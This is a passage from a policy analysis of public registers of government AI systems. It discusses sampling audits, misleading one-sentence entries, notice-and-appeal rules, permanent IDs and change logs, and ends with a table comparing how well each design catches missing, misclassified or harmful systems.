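GAO checked two DHS entries and found that one wasn't AI. If only 5% of entries had been wrong, a random check of two would have had about a 10% chance of finding an error. GAO didn't choose the two at random, so the result doesn't prove that the error rate was higher, but it is a good reason to check more entries.

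The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong entry. If the evidence is so thin that the auditor misses half of them, the chance of catching at least one in 60 checks drops from 95% to 78%. This is another reason to attach documents. An auditor who can demand internal files will do better than a journalist, who has only what the agency publishes.

Sampling can also reveal that errors exist, but it doesn't fix them all. If 5% of the 3,611 US entries were wrong, about 180 would have errors, and an auditor who sampled 60 entries would find about three. The agency would still have to find the rest. But officials who know that an auditor might choose any entry have more reason to get all of them right.

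Random checks will never find a missing system, however many an auditor does, because the sample comes from the list.

### Systems that harm people

A complete, correctly classified inventory with real safeguards can still include a harmful system. Readers who try to identify one from a short description will often be wrong. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, note that most descriptions in the US inventory are a single sentence, which makes false alarms more likely.

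One of their examples is an Energy Department project to test AI control of nuclear reactors. Engineers have long used automated control in nuclear plants, and the project began under the previous administration, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Another is a Bureau of Prisons tool that would predict misconduct by new inmates. Prisons have for decades used statistics to assign security levels, though Sanders and Schneier add that such methods are often biased and ineffective.

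The prison example shows that an alarm can be reasonable even if the practice is old. Mistaken alarms are also less harmful than they seem if the agency answers questions about them, because a good answer can settle the matter. But agencies don't have to reply. Short entries can also be falsely reassuring, since a harmful tool may have a dull description. Adding two sentences about what happens to people after the AI produces its output would help with both mistaken alarms and false reassurance, and would be more useful than adding several checkboxes.

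People affected by a system often know about errors that no inventory records. A claimant knows that the income figure is wrong, or that the debt belongs to someone else. But they can connect the mistake to AI only if they are told AI was involved, and get it corrected only if someone is required to hear their complaint. That may be partly why New York City received so few complaints about hiring tools.

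According to Sanders and Schneier, a French law dating from 2016 requires agencies to notify people when an algorithm automates an administrative decision about them, allows appeals to a human, and opens the algorithms to public records requests. They call it arguably the international gold standard, but give no evidence of how often French agencies obey it. They also praise Canada's rules on impact assessments, though Canadian agencies have published few of these assessments.

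Appeals can produce useful evidence if the agency publishes the results. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal and 30 win. At least 30 of the 1,000 decisions, or 3%, needed correcting. The real number could be much higher, because many people with a good case never appeal. A high success rate should still prompt an investigation, especially if most of the winners belong to one group.

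Notices could also expose tools missing from the register, since someone who receives a notice can check whether the tool is listed. This won't catch every omission, because an agency that has forgotten about a tool will probably forget to send the notices too.

An AI tool can harm people without making a decision they could appeal. The Social Security Administration uses a model to find disability claims that are likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is ready, so that staff can decide them quickly. An applicant whom the model wrongly passes over waits longer and has no reason to suspect that a model was involved. Das and colleagues found that agencies classed almost half of such sorting tools as high-impact. Agencies didn't have to answer the safeguard questions for the rest, even though these tools influence who gets a quick decision and who gets extra scrutiny. Comparing waiting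 times across groups of applicants would reveal this kind of harm much better than an appeals process.

### Keeping the old answers

All of these designs work better if outsiders can follow a system over time. Das and colleagues could trace only 150 uses through all three releases of the US inventory, although the first release had 710 entries. If each use had a permanent public ID, anyone could have quickly matched its entries across releases. Agencies would also need to record when they merge, split or rename entries. Otherwise, they could hide an old tool's awkward history by giving it a new ID.

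A change log would preserve answers like those Homeland Security erased when it downgraded its traveler identity tool. Das and colleagues also want public files to show whether a field is empty because the agency failed to answer, the question no longer applies, an update is pending, or the law allows the agency to withhold the answer. A single code in each empty field would be enough, and it would keep readers from suspecting a cover-up when OMB had only changed the form.

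The European rules require providers to give a reference that makes a system traceable and to keep their entries up to date, but the articles on the database don't require the Commission to keep earlier versions. Canada has a more immediate chance to adopt permanent IDs and a record of changes, because its second register is due by the end of 2026. If that register replaces the first one without them, readers will have the same trouble comparing the two as they do in the United States.

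The ratings below assume that someone outside the agency uses the information.

| Design | Missing system | Wrong category | Nonexistent safeguard | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Specific reason for every category change | No | Yes, for changes | No | No |
| Registration of systems declared not high-risk | No | Yes, if the entry gives reasons | No | No |
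| Attached test results | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the tester is independent | Sometimes |
| Random checks by an auditor | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Notice and appeal | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if people can recognize the harm |
| Permanent IDs and change logs | Only if an entry disappears | Reveal downgrades | Reveal erased answers | No |
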